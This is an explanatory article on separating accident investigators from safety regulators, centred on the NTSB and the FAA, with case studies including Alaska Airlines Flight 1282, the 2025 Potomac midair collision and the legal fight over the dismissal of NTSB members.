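# Two-Headed Regulation: Separating Safety Investigators from Regulators

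## The NTSB and the FAA: who does what after an air accident

Two-headed regulation divides responsibility for safety between two public bodies. The regulator makes, applies and enforces binding safety rules. The other body works out why accidents happen, or judges how dangerous something is before an accident, and can only advise. In the best-known example, from the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil flying and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. Health care, nuclear power and the chemical industry have versions of the same split, and the AI incidents of 2026 have prompted calls for an investigator like the NTSB.

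The FAA is part of the US Department of Transportation. Congress requires it to promote safe flight by writing the regulations its Administrator finds necessary. It certifies aircraft designs, the factories that build the aircraft and the people who fly them. One of its quickest tools is the airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect or repair every aircraft of a given type.

The NTSB sits outside the Department of Transportation. It investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, along with significant accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines and in commercial spaceflight. The president nominates and the Senate confirms its board of up to five members. According to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the agency had 416 employees at the end of September 2025, down from a high of 445 the year before, and an annual budget of $145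 million. It has asked for $187 million for 2027, but the extra $42 million would pay for moving its headquarters. Each year it takes on more than 1,300 new accidents and incidents in the United States and helps with about 450 abroad.

NTSB staff issue most investigation reports on the board's behalf. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the agency finished 1,436 investigation reports that year, 1,357 of them on aviation, and sent investigators to 242 domestic cases. The board members themselves adopted 18 of the reports, and staff issued the rest.

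The NTSB establishes why an accident or incident happened and recommends changes, but it cannot order them. It has no authority to regulate equipment, people or operations, or to start enforcement action against anyone. It does make binding decisions in one area that has little to do with accident investigation. When the FAA suspends a pilot's licence, for example, the pilot can appeal to the NTSB, whose judges hear the case. The NTSB received about 280 such appeals in 2025.

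### Flight 1282: the grounding order

At about 5:13 p.m. on 5 January 2024, six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon, a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737-9 flying as Alaska Airlines Flight 1282. The aircraft was climbing through 14,830 feet, and the cabin lost pressure at once. The panel was a door plug, about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high, which fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra emergency exit. Of the 177 people on board, seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries, and the crew returned to Portland. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about three months earlier.

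Alaska Airlines immediately and voluntarily took its other 737-9s out of service as a precaution. The next day the FAA issued an emergency directive that prohibited any 737-9 with a door plug from flying until its operator had inspected the plug and corrected any fault, using a method the FAA approved. The order grounded 171 aircraft.

US agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and take comments before the rule binds anyone. The FAA skipped that step and explained why in the version it later published, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024). Administrative law lets an agency dispense with prior comment for "good cause", and the FAA judged that the risk of losing another plug in flight met that standard, so it invited comments afterwards. It could also act before anyone knew why the plug had come off, because it had only to determine that the same unsafe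 condition was likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design.

The grounding lasted much longer than the inspections themselves required. The FAA first estimated that the work would take four to eight hours per aircraft (*Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*, 2024). But Boeing had to supply inspection instructions that the FAA would accept, and it had to revise the first version, which it offered on 8 January. The FAA also wanted to review data from an initial 40 inspections before letting the fleet fly. It gave its approval on 24 January, and *Committee Leaders' Statement on the FAA's Ungrounding of Boeing MAX-9 Aircraft* (Graves, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) welcomed the decision on behalf of the House committee responsible for aviation. By the end of the month operators had inspected all but four of the aircraft and found the bolts in place on every plug they checked.

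The FAA also used its authority over the manufacturer. In January it stopped Boeing from expanding production of the 737 MAX, the family that includes the 737-9. It put more inspectors into the factory, carried out a six-week audit, and at the end of February gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan for fixing its quality problems. It also opened its own investigation, which it said would determine whether Boeing had failed to build aircraft that matched their approved design and complied with the regulations. The NTSB was responsible for explaining the accident, and the FAA told the public more than once that the NTSB was in charge of that.

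### Flight 1282: the investigation

NTSB investigators left Washington on 6 January, the day of the grounding order, and reached Portland that afternoon. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the board, went with them. The investigators split into groups for structures, metallurgy, aircraft systems, flight operations and cabin safety, and another group later travelled to Seattle to study how Boeing had built the aircraft.

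Under the NTSB's party system, organisations with relevant knowledge supply experts who work on an investigation under the NTSB's direction. The parties in this case were Boeing, its fuselage supplier Spirit AeroSystems, Alaska Airlines, three unions and the FAA. The FAA therefore took part in an inquiry that it did not run and that would later examine the FAA's own conduct. The NTSB can subpoena evidence for an investigation, but it cannot compel Boeing or the FAA to change anything.

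In a preliminary report in February 2024, the NTSB found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug down were missing before it blew off, according to Good Morning America. The metal around the bolt holes lacked the damage that bolts would have caused if they had been in place when the plug tore free.

The NTSB took much longer to work out how the bolts came to be missing, and its full reconstruction is in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025). The fuselage had arrived at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, with the bolts fitted. Someone there opened the plug, which required removing the bolts, so that workers could redo some rivets next to it. Boeing's procedures called for a removal record, a document that lists the parts removed and specifies the inspection required after they are refitted, but nobody created one. On 19 September 2023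 someone closed the plug without its bolts, during a shift when nobody from the door team was on duty. Workers later covered the empty holes with insulation, and without a removal record the quality inspector had no prompt to check the plug. Over the following flights the plug moved upwards by fractions of an inch until it came free.

Investigators never learned who had opened the plug or who had closed it. The only worker on the door team with experience of opening plugs had been on leave that day. Investigators also had no cockpit audio of the accident, because the voice recorder held only two hours of sound and had recorded over it. The NTSB had asked the FAA in 2018 to require 25-hour recorders on new aircraft, and it repeated the request in its report on this accident.

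The NTSB also wanted to know whether pressure on the production line had played a part. Interviews with a few workers gave mixed answers, so the agency designed a survey of Boeing employees for October 2024, but Boeing's machinists went on strike for seven weeks. In December the NTSB dropped the survey, saying the answers would no longer reflect the factory as it was in September 2023. It left the question of Boeing's safety culture unresolved.

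In August 2024, the NTSB held a two-day public hearing in Washington on Boeing's manufacturing and the FAA's oversight of it. Witnesses from Boeing and the FAA gave evidence. Boeing, which had by then broken the NTSB's rules on disclosing information about an investigation, was not a party to the hearing.

### Flight 1282: the findings

On 24 June 2025, more than seventeen months after the accident, the four sitting board members met in public and unanimously adopted the report. They also adopted a probable cause, the NTSB's formal finding of why an accident happened. This finding does not establish legal liability and carries no penalty.

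The members attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to give its workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow the parts-removal procedure consistently. They cited the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as a contributing factor, because the agency had not made sure that Boeing dealt with a repeated and systemic problem. Homendy said at the meeting that the deficiencies should have been evident to both Boeing and the FAA, CBS News reported.

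The case against the FAA rests on its own records. Boeing's written instruction for removing parts had caused trouble for at least ten years, and Boeing had substantively revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023. The instruction came up in 16 regulatory compliance issues between 2018 and 2023, nine disclosed by Boeing and seven raised by the FAA. The FAA accepted each remedy Boeing proposed, and each time the problem came back. In the year to September 2023, the FAA's routine audits recorded 68 alleged breaches at Renton, none of which referred specifically to the parts-removal instruction.

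The NTSB put this down largely to the FAA's systems for planning audits. A software tool rated each factory's risk, and managers used the rating to set the year's inspections. The inspectors interviewed knew about the tool, but none could explain how it chose areas for them to concentrate on. It was unclear whether the tool used past audit findings at all. The FAA also typically kept its enforcement records for only five years, which made a ten-year pattern hard to see. Only five FAA inspectors were assigned to the whole 737 production programme when the accident aircraft was in the factory.

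One board member, Todd Inman, went further in a separate statement. He complained that the FAA had not provided enough inspectors to cover every shift on Boeing's factory floor, and called for an examination of the agency's entire system of certification and oversight.

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, an internal watchdog, had been auditing the FAA's oversight of Boeing since 2022 and reported similar weaknesses in October 2024. This makes the NTSB's criticism more credible, since two inquiries with different starting points reached much the same conclusions. The FAA had begun to respond before the board voted, answering the audit with a list of actions and target dates, some as late as March 2028.

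The board issued 19 new safety recommendations along with the probable cause, 11 to the FAA and eight to Boeing. A safety recommendation is a published proposal for a specific change, addressed to a named body. The recipient may decline it, though the Department of Transportation must respond to any that concern its agencies. The board asked the FAA to rebuild its surveillance, audit-planning and record-keeping systems so that inspectors could spot recurring problems, to keep records for longer than five years, and to convene an independent panel on Boeing's safety culture. It asked Boeing for structured and documented on-the-job training, and for clearer guidance on when a worker must create a removal record.

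One recommendation shows the division of powers. After the accident, Boeing and Spirit developed a modified door plug, with extra devices to hold it in place even if someone forgets the bolts. The NTSB thought every 737 with such a plug should have the modification, including aircraft already in service. It could not require this, so it recommended that the FAA, after certifying the new design, issue an airworthiness directive to make airlines fit it. The FAA could decide whether to do so.

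Another board member, Michael Graham, counted at least 20 actions that Boeing had taken before the recommendations came out, some of them under the plan that the FAA had demanded in February 2024. The FAA took a day to issue the grounding order and did not need to know what had caused the accident first. The NTSB needed well over a year to explain the accident, and much of what it recommended dealt with problems in training, records and audits, which inspecting door plugs would not have fixed.

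### From the Air Safety Board to full separation

Congress took almost fifty years to arrive at this arrangement. Under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, the Department of Commerce both regulated flying and investigated the causes of crashes. Congress first tried to create a separate investigator in the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, which set up a Civil Aeronautics Authority and, within it, a three-member Air Safety Board to investigate accidents. In 1940, according to Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?*, a new Civil Aeronautics Board took over accident investigation, along with safety rulemaking and the economic regulation of airlines. The body that wrote the safety rules therefore also had to find any weaknesses in them that a crash exposed.

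Congress separated these jobs again in 1958, when it created the Federal Aviation Agency, the forerunner of today's FAA. The new agency took charge of safety rules, and the Civil Aeronautics Board kept accident investigation. The agency was also expected to promote aviation. The *Independent Federal Aviation Agency Act of 1975* (1975), a U.S. Senate bill to make the FAA independent again, describes the agency's original purpose as providing for both the "regulation and promotion of civil aviation".

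The Department of Transportation opened in 1967 and absorbed the Federal Aviation Agency, which became the Federal Aviation Administration. Congress set up the NTSB at the same time and gave it the Civil Aeronautics Board's accident work, along with investigations in other kinds of transport. According to the NTSB's own history, the idea was that a single organisation with a clear mission could do more for safety than separate agencies for each mode. The NTSB was nominally independent from the start, but it was still inside the department that housed the FAA, and honest investigators might well find fault with that department.

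Congress ended this with the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974. The Act is one title of the *Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (U.S. Congress, 1975), a larger law that also covers hazardous cargo and was enacted on 3 January 1975. In the Act's opening findings, Congress reasoned that the NTSB must vigorously investigate accidents in industries that other agencies regulate and continually review those agencies' practices and regulations. This work may lead to conclusions that are critical of the agencies or their officials. Congress concluded that no federal agency could do it properly unless it was "totally separate and independent from any other department, bureau, commission, or agency".

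The Act also explicitly tasked the NTSB with evaluating how well other government agencies protect transport safety. The NTSB left the Department of Transportation on 1 April 1975, while the FAA remained part of it.

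## Which tasks are separated, and why

When Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in 1975, it left most other civil aviation tasks with the FAA. A single safety agency could perform at least seven tasks, and the American system separates fewer of them than the phrase "two-headed" suggests.

| Task | Who holds it in US civil aviation |
|---|---|
| Promoting the industry | The FAA, under a duty that Congress softened in 1996 |
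| Operating a service | The FAA, which runs air traffic control |
| Making safety rules | The FAA |
| Certifying aircraft, companies and people | The FAA, partly through manufacturers' employees |
| Enforcing the rules | The FAA |
| Hearing appeals | The NTSB, for licences and some fines |
| Investigating accidents | The NTSB leads and alone decides the probable cause; the FAA also investigates |

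The appeals look out of place in an agency that otherwise only advises. In licence cases, either side can appeal a ruling by one of the NTSB's judges to the board itself, according to the NTSB's *Office of Administrative Law Judges*. People contesting an FAA fine used to have to make their final appeal to the head of the FAA, according to *Adjudication of Civil Penalties Under the Federal Aviation Act* (1991), a study for ACUS, a federal body that advises on agency procedure. The NTSB now hears some of those appeals too, under the U.S. Code's *Civil aircraft accident investigations* and the section that follows it.

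The NTSB can overrule the FAA, so the two-headed model must allow the investigator to make some binding decisions. It requires only that the investigator not write the rules or bring cases under them. Hearing appeals is compatible with that, since the agency that suspended a licence is badly placed to judge its own decision. Having one body investigate crashes and hear appeals does carry some risk, because the board could blame a pilot for a crash and later hear the same pilot's appeal, although it must decide appeals on the hearing record.

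The FAA has its own accident investigation office. The FAA's *Office of Accident Investigation & Prevention* describes it as the agency's principal organisation for investigating accidents and working with the NTSB. Its standing instructions are in *Aircraft Accident and Incident Notification, Investigation, and Reporting* (2021). FAA investigators must determine whether any of nine FAA responsibilities played a part in an event. Some concern other people's conduct, such as the competence of licensed pilots or breaches of the regulations. Others concern the adequacy of the regulations themselves and the FAA's own performance, including its oversight. On paper, the FAA must therefore examine much the same questions about itself that the NTSB examined after Flight 1282.

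Under the U.S. Code, the NTSB must let the Secretary of Transportation, which in practice means the FAA, join an aircraft investigation when the department's duties require it. But the Secretary "may not participate in establishing probable cause".

That separation protects judgement more than fact-finding. Jeff Guzzetti, an FAA official who had earlier spent 18 years at the NTSB, wrote in *Alliance or Rebellion* (2016) that the NTSB had fewer than 120 air safety investigators, while the FAA had 40,000 people. By his account, NTSB staff travel to fewer than 15 per cent of the accidents they must explain, and for many of the rest they depend on what an FAA inspector finds and passes on. This hardly matters when a light aircraft has run out of fuel, but it would matter if a crash followed bad work by a repair shop that the same FAA office had approved.

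### An agency that regulates its own service

The FAA both runs air traffic control and regulates its safety. No other agency in the Department of Transportation both operates and regulates a transport service, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *ATC Reform* (2017). The Federal Railroad Administration, for example, regulates railways but does not dispatch trains. A Senate subcommittee had already found a conflict of interest in combining these two roles in the 1930s, after an airliner crash killed a senator.

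In 2004 the FAA tried a partial remedy by setting up an office to oversee its air traffic arm, the Air Traffic Organization. According to AVweb's *Your FAA At Work…*, a national commission had recommended separate oversight in 1997, as had the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, in 2001. The office's powers include auditing the air traffic arm and approving new standards for how far apart aircraft must fly, according to the FAA's *Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service*. Under a change the FAA (2023) announced, the office's head reports directly to the FAA Administrator as well as to the agency's safety chief. The Administrator is also in charge of the air traffic arm, so the office and the organization it oversees still report to the same person.

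Many countries have gone further in separating air traffic control from safety regulation. New Zealand moved air traffic control into a government corporation in 1987 and kept safety regulation in the government. The Eno Center for Transportation counted more than 60 countries that had since done something similar. France kept both tasks in government but put them in different departments. In the United States, bills to split the FAA cleared a House committee in 2016 and 2018 but then stalled because business and private aviation groups objected, according to the Reason Foundation's *Fixing FAA's air traffic control safety conflict*.

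The foundation has long campaigned for the split, so its examples of the FAA being lenient with its own staff need some caution, though one is at least specific. In 2009 a Northwest Airlines flight passed over Minneapolis, its destination, and kept going towards Canada. The FAA immediately took away the pilots' licences. Its own controllers took more than an hour to alert the military, when they should have taken ten minutes, and the foundation found no record that the FAA did anything about the delay.

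There is also an argument for keeping the tasks together. When the FAA (2026) announced the largest reorganisation in its history, it kept air traffic control, rulemaking and certification in one agency and created a single office to manage safety across all of them. Its reason was that separate offices had been using different safety measures and sharing too little data.

### The argument for an outside investigator

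The case for separating investigation from regulation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A regulator's rules or oversight can be among the causes of an accident.
2. A body is a poor judge of its own faults.
3. An investigator who works under the regulator shares the regulator's interest in the answer.
4. So the investigator must stand outside the regulator.

The deadliest US air accident since 2001 is a good test of this. On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. Homendy (2026) gave Congress the full analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

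The FAA had charted a helicopter route along the Potomac that passed under the approach to one of the airport's runways. A helicopter following the chart over the east bank at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below a landing aircraft. The helicopter in this accident was too high and collided with the jet at about 278 feet. But the margin was so thin even at the permitted height that the NTSB listed the placement of the route among the causes, as Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026) reported. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) counts 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. The case supports the first premise, which requires only that regulators sometimes contribute to accidents.

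The FAA also had many warnings. Between October 2021 and December 2024, aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. An automated FAA system produced 874 reports of possible risk in the area between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers in the air traffic arm classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls. Homendy says the reviews were subjective and focused more on compliance with regulations than on risk. FAA officials conceded at the NTSB's hearing that the air traffic arm had missed the warning signs.

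Some of this is easier to see in hindsight, but controllers at the airport's tower had judged the danger well and could not get the FAA to act on it. It is therefore too blunt to say that the agency was a poor judge of its own faults. After a near miss in 2013 between a military helicopter and a regional jet in the same area, a group of controllers proposed moving or eliminating that stretch of the route, and they repeated the proposal in later years. They recalled getting little explanation of why their superiors had not acted. They also asked the FAA to mark the danger areas on the helicopter chart, but it refused because its charting rules reserved "hotspots" for traffic on the ground.

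The FAA was also slack with its own controllers after the crash. Department of Transportation rules call for alcohol tests within two hours of such an accident where possible, and drug tests within four. The FAA imposes similar requirements on airlines. Its air traffic arm took almost three and a half hours to decide to test the controllers, who had gone home by then. It tested them for drugs some 18 to 20 hours after the collision and never tested them for alcohol. The NTSB found no sign that any of them had been impaired, but it had no test result to rule out alcohol.

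The best evidence on whether an internal investigator would share the regulator's interest comes from the witnesses. Some air traffic staff told the NTSB that they feared retaliation for raising safety problems. One specialist would not speak to investigators until her retirement was final. At the hearing, the NTSB had to seat FAA managers apart from their subordinates because it was concerned that the managers' presence was influencing the answers. An investigator who worked for the FAA Administrator would have been asking these people to criticise their managers to a colleague.

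But this premise does not hold everywhere. The Department of Transportation's inspector general belongs to the same department as the FAA and still published an unflattering audit of the FAA's oversight of Boeing. Guzzetti, who used to lead such audits, explains that the law bars officials from interfering with them and gives the inspector general access to virtually any FAA document, access the NTSB lacks. The inspector general also reports to Congress. Legal protection can evidently substitute partly for organisational separation, at least when the investigator can also see the files and report outside the department.

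### Taking promotion away from the regulator

Another way to deal with a conflict of interest is to remove the conflicting task. Congress did this with the Atomic Energy Commission, which carried out research and development for the nuclear industry while regulating its safety. According to the Eno Center for Transportation, Congress split the commission in 1975. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over the research. The latter became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

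This separation did not produce a two-headed system, because the NRC both regulates reactors and investigates what goes wrong at them. Congress later asked whether nuclear power needed an independent investigator, and the NRC commissioned a study that compared nuclear with aviation practice and considered several possible organisations. The United States has never set up an equivalent of the NTSB for civil reactors. A regulator that no longer promotes its industry has less reason to be lenient with it, but still has a reason to be lenient about its own failings.

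The FAA's duty to promote aviation, which dated from 1958, lasted much longer. Critics said this "dual mandate" to both promote and regulate aviation encouraged regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to favour the interests of the industry it oversees.

In May 1996, a ValuJet airliner caught fire after take-off from Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing 110 people. The crash ended the mandate, at least on paper. ValuJet was a fast-growing budget airline with a record of minor accidents and forced landings. The historian Stephen Mihm recounts in the Los Angeles Times' *The FAA has always been cozy with the aviation industry* that the FAA insisted even after the crash that the airline was safe. The fire started among oxygen generators that a contractor had wrongly sent as cargo. The NTSB's 1997 report blamed the contractor, the airline, and the FAA's failure to require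 smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold.

Congress changed the FAA's mandate later in 1996, and the sponsors said they had abolished the conflict. According to Mihm, the law replaced "promoting" aviation with "encouraging" it and put more emphasis on safety. The committee that settled the final text said the change did not "require any changes to the FAA's current organization or functions". The change was meant to address public perceptions of a conflict, and it probably had little effect on how inspectors treated airlines. According to the Reason Foundation, the FAA still has a duty to promote commercial spaceflight, which it also regulates.

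Mihm proposed giving a single agency, most likely the NTSB, the power to make and enforce rules, and leaving the FAA to promote the industry. The agency making the rules would then have no duty to promote the industry. But the NTSB would investigate crashes that its own rules had failed to prevent, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did after 1940.

### The 737 MAX: when other countries investigate

Mihm was writing in 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. A Lion Air crash off Indonesia in October 2018 killed 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines crash the following March killed 157. In both, a faulty reading from a single sensor led new flight-control software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

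The FAA had approved the aircraft, but it had delegated parts of the safety certification to Boeing, whose employees, according to the Los Angeles Times column, in effect took on a role that FAA regulators once performed. Delegation gives the FAA engineering knowledge that it would struggle to hire, but it also means that the manufacturer pays some of the people who check its design for the FAA. The House committee responsible for aviation reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who were authorised to act for the FAA knew this and did not tell the agency.

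The NTSB did not lead either inquiry. Under international rules, the country where an accident happens normally investigates it, and the country that designed the aircraft sends a representative. For American aircraft, the representative typically comes from the NTSB, and the FAA supplies a technical adviser. So governments that had no part in the American certification made the official judgement on it. Indonesia's final report, in October 2019, found that the design had relied on a single sensor and on wrong assumptions about how pilots would react. It also criticised the airline's maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency. The NTSB had already sent the FAA seven recommendations in September 2019 on how to assess pilots' likely reactions when certifying a design.

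Ethiopia took until December 2022 to publish its final report, and the NTSB objected to parts of it. Both agreed that the software had pushed the nose down in response to false sensor readings. The Ethiopian investigators attributed the sensor's failure to an electrical fault dating from the aircraft's manufacture, while the NTSB said the evidence pointed to a collision with an object, probably a bird. The NTSB also thought the report neglected the crew's performance. International rules entitle a participating country to have its comments either reflected in a final report or attached to it. The NTSB complained that Ethiopia had not attached the agency's latest comments, and published them itself.

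Both governments had something at stake, since Ethiopia owns the airline and the United States is home to Boeing and the FAA. The NTSB had some credibility on the question of the bird because it had already told the FAA that the FAA's methods were at fault. France's investigators, who had helped with the inquiry, also made similar criticisms of the Ethiopian report. The NTSB's separation from the FAA does not settle whether it was right about the bird, but outsiders can compare the competing public accounts, which they could not have done if the FAA had been the only American body with access to the evidence.

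### What separation costs

An outside investigator lacks easy access to the regulator's expertise. The NTSB partly makes up for this by bringing FAA staff into its investigations under the party system and by using FAA inspectors at crash sites its own people cannot reach. Guzzetti argues that such cooperation need not compromise the NTSB as long as both agencies are open about it. His argument is persuasive for accidents in which the FAA's conduct is not in question, but when it is, the NTSB needs enough staff of its own to check what the FAA tells it.

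Two investigations can also get in each other's way. After a US cargo jet crashed overseas in 2010, the FAA asked the airline for its maintenance records. The airline at first refused, saying the NTSB was in charge and the FAA would have to go through it. The two agencies settled the matter in June 2014 with a joint policy. It gives the NTSB's investigation priority, but lets the FAA get information directly from companies when needed to keep other aircraft safe, and requires the FAA to share what it gets. Agencies can also use avoiding duplication as an excuse to withhold information. During the Potomac inquiry, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*, the FAA's air traffic arm declined to give the NTSB detailed safety data because of concerns about duplicating work.

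Separation has done less to slow the response. The FAA can act without waiting for the NTSB, as it did when it grounded planes after Flight 1282. According to an FAA presentation, its staff can also open a separate investigation if they find an unsafe condition in any of the agency's nine areas of responsibility. The NTSB, in turn, can make recommendations before it finishes its final report. The FAA restricted the airspace around Reagan National immediately after the Potomac collision. On 11 March 2025 the NTSB urged it to close the dangerous section of the helicopter route whenever aircraft were using the runway concerned. Three days later the FAA removed the section from its charts, which Homendy says went further than the NTSB had asked.

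### Britain's investigator inside a ministry

The strongest objection to the American model is that other countries manage with less separation. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch is part of the Department for Transport, and its chief inspector reports to the transport secretary. This arrangement would not meet the standard that Congress set in 1974.

The difference is that Britain's regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, is outside the department and has its own board, while NATS provides most air traffic control. The investigator therefore belongs to the department but does not work for the regulator or the air traffic service, the two bodies whose faults it is most likely to uncover. By contrast, the NTSB and the FAA belonged to the same department from 1967 to 1975.

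The British branch does criticise the regulator. After an aircraft crashed during a display at Shoreham in 2015 and killed 11 people on the ground, the branch made a long series of recommendations to the Civil Aviation Authority, many of them about how the authority oversaw air displays. The conflict-of-interest argument therefore supports separating the investigator from the regulator, but it doesn't strictly require as much separation as Congress created. Still, the Civil Aviation Authority is accountable to the transport secretary, as the Eno Center for Transportation notes, and so is the chief inspector. If an accident raised doubts about the ministry's decisions, such as how it had set up or supervised the authority, the chief inspector would be reporting to a minister with a stake in the findings.

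## Independence from government and from the regulator

An investigator can stand outside the regulator and still depend on the government, as Britain's does. Independence is a bundle of separate protections, and a government can grant some and withhold others. Six of them are easy to check in a country's law:

- whether a statute or only an executive order founded the body
- who appoints its members, and whether the parties must balance
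- whether the government can dismiss them at will
- who controls the budget
- who chooses what to investigate
- whether the body can publish without another agency's clearance

The international standards are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) maintains the annex. A government that departs from a standard must notify ICAO, but ICAO cannot force it to comply. Regulation (EU) No 996/2010, by contrast, is directly binding in every EU member state.

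| Protection | NTSB | Annex 13 | Regulation 996/2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | Statute; outside any department since 1975 | Each state must have an authority independent of its aviation authorities | Each state must have a permanent authority, "functionally independent" of aviation authorities |
| Appointment | President nominates, Senate confirms; at most three of five members from one party | No rule | The head must have experience and competence in aviation safety |
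| Dismissal | Only for cause under the statute, but a federal judge declined to enforce this in October 2026 | No rule | Investigators must have a status that guarantees their independence |
| Budget | Congress sets it, and sees what the board asked for | No rule | Enough to carry out the authority's functions |
| Choice of cases | Must investigate civil aviation accidents; may take up others | Must investigate accidents, and serious incidents to all but the lightest aircraft | Similar duty; may take up others |
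| Publication | No clearance by other agencies | Final report public, if possible within 12 months | Final report public, if possible within 12 months |

Both Annex 13 and the EU regulation mainly protect the conduct of an investigation. Under the regulation, investigators may not take instructions from anybody about a case, and the authority they work for must be independent of anyone whose interests could conflict with its task. An office inside a ministry can meet that test if the ministry does not interfere in its investigations. Neither text specifies when a government may dismiss the head of the authority.

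The US president may remove a member of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) before the end of a five-year term only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The president must choose at least three of the five members for their technical knowledge, in fields such as accident reconstruction or human factors. The president picks the chair with the Senate's consent.

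The NTSB depends on Congress for money every year, so politics can always affect its budget. But whenever it sends a budget request to the White House, it must send Congress a copy at the same time, and no other agency may insist on approving the request first. The White House therefore cannot hide from Congress what the investigators said they needed. The same rule covers the NTSB's testimony to Congress and its comments on bills. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, has faced White House proposals to end its funding altogether.

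In aviation, the NTSB has little choice about whether to investigate, which protects it because nobody can tell it to skip an embarrassing crash. In other kinds of transport, it has more discretion and can investigate any accident it considers catastrophic or part of a recurring problem. The government can take the lead away from the NTSB in one case, when the attorney general, after consulting the NTSB's chair, decides that an accident may have been an intentional crime. The NTSB must then give priority to the FBI.

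### The dismissal of Alvin Brown

On 5 May 2025, Alvin Brown, a Democrat and the board's vice chairman, received a brief email from a White House personnel official. The email ended his membership immediately and gave no reason, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. His term had more than a year and a half left.

Brown sued in June. Democracy Forward's *Brown v. Trump amended complaint* (2025), which his lawyers filed later, names Homendy among the defendants because she chairs the board. He asked the court to declare his removal unlawful and let him back into his office.

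The administration argued that the restriction on dismissing members was itself unconstitutional, rather than resting its case on inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Brown's side replied, in Democracy Forward's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025), that Congress could protect NTSB members because the agency lacks "substantial executive power". The Supreme Court had used that phrase in 2020, when it said Congress could still protect the members of expert commissions that lacked it. The argument suited the NTSB better than it would have suited most agencies, because the NTSB cannot make or enforce safety rules.

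In December 2025 Brown added a claim of racial discrimination. Robert Primus made a similar claim after the president removed him from the Surface Transportation Board, the economic regulator of railways. Both men are Black, and Brown said there was a pattern of firing Black commissioners across the government, as Fortune (2025) reported. The White House has said the president had the right to dismiss them.

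Judge Dabney Friedrich put the main claim on hold because the Supreme Court was about to decide a case on the same question. In the meantime, the Senate voted 50–45 on party lines in February 2026 to confirm John DeLeeuw, an American Airlines executive and pilot, for the rest of Brown's term, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Confirms Trump’s Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat* (2026). DeLeeuw took the oath in March. In April Brown sued again to have DeLeeuw removed, arguing that he held the seat unlawfully, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Deleeuw*.

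In March 2026 the president fired a second member, Todd Inman, who had criticised the FAA's oversight after Flight 1282. Inman had been the lead board member at the scene of the Potomac collision and had overseen the early investigation of a UPS cargo plane crash that killed 15 people in Kentucky. Dismissals from independent agencies were extremely unusual before 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Since then the president has also fired members of several other commissions, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

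### Trump v. Slaughter

The case Friedrich was waiting for concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. In March 2025 the president fired its two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to remove them only on the same three grounds as an NTSB member. The Supreme Court had upheld that protection in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*.

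On 29 June 2026 the court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three. The majority's argument in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) runs as follows:

1. The Constitution gives the executive power to one person, the president.
2. Officials who exercise that power do so on the president's behalf.
3. The president can answer for them to the voters only if free to remove them.
4. The FTC exercises executive power, since it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court.
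5. So Congress may not restrict the removal of its members.

The majority overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Sonia Sotomayor's dissent pointed out that the Constitution has no general provision on removing officials and that the convention that drafted it did not debate the subject. She also predicted chaos in the lower courts over which officials the ruling covered. On the same day, the court upheld Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal because of the institution's distinct history.

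The opinion is harder to apply to an investigator. The majority contrasts the power to sue with powers of "an investigative and informative nature", which an earlier decision had treated as help for Congress in its work. It adds that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist it with its functions. This seems to support the NTSB's independence, because the NTSB is tasked with evaluating other agencies. But elsewhere the majority calls both investigative and prosecutorial powers "quintessentially executive". It also counts deciding cases inside an agency as executive power, which would seem to cover the NTSB's licence appeals.

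In a December 2025 opinion published by Democracy Docket (2025), some appeals court judges had already suggested that the 1935 precedent might now protect only purely advisory bodies, such as the US Commission on Civil Rights.

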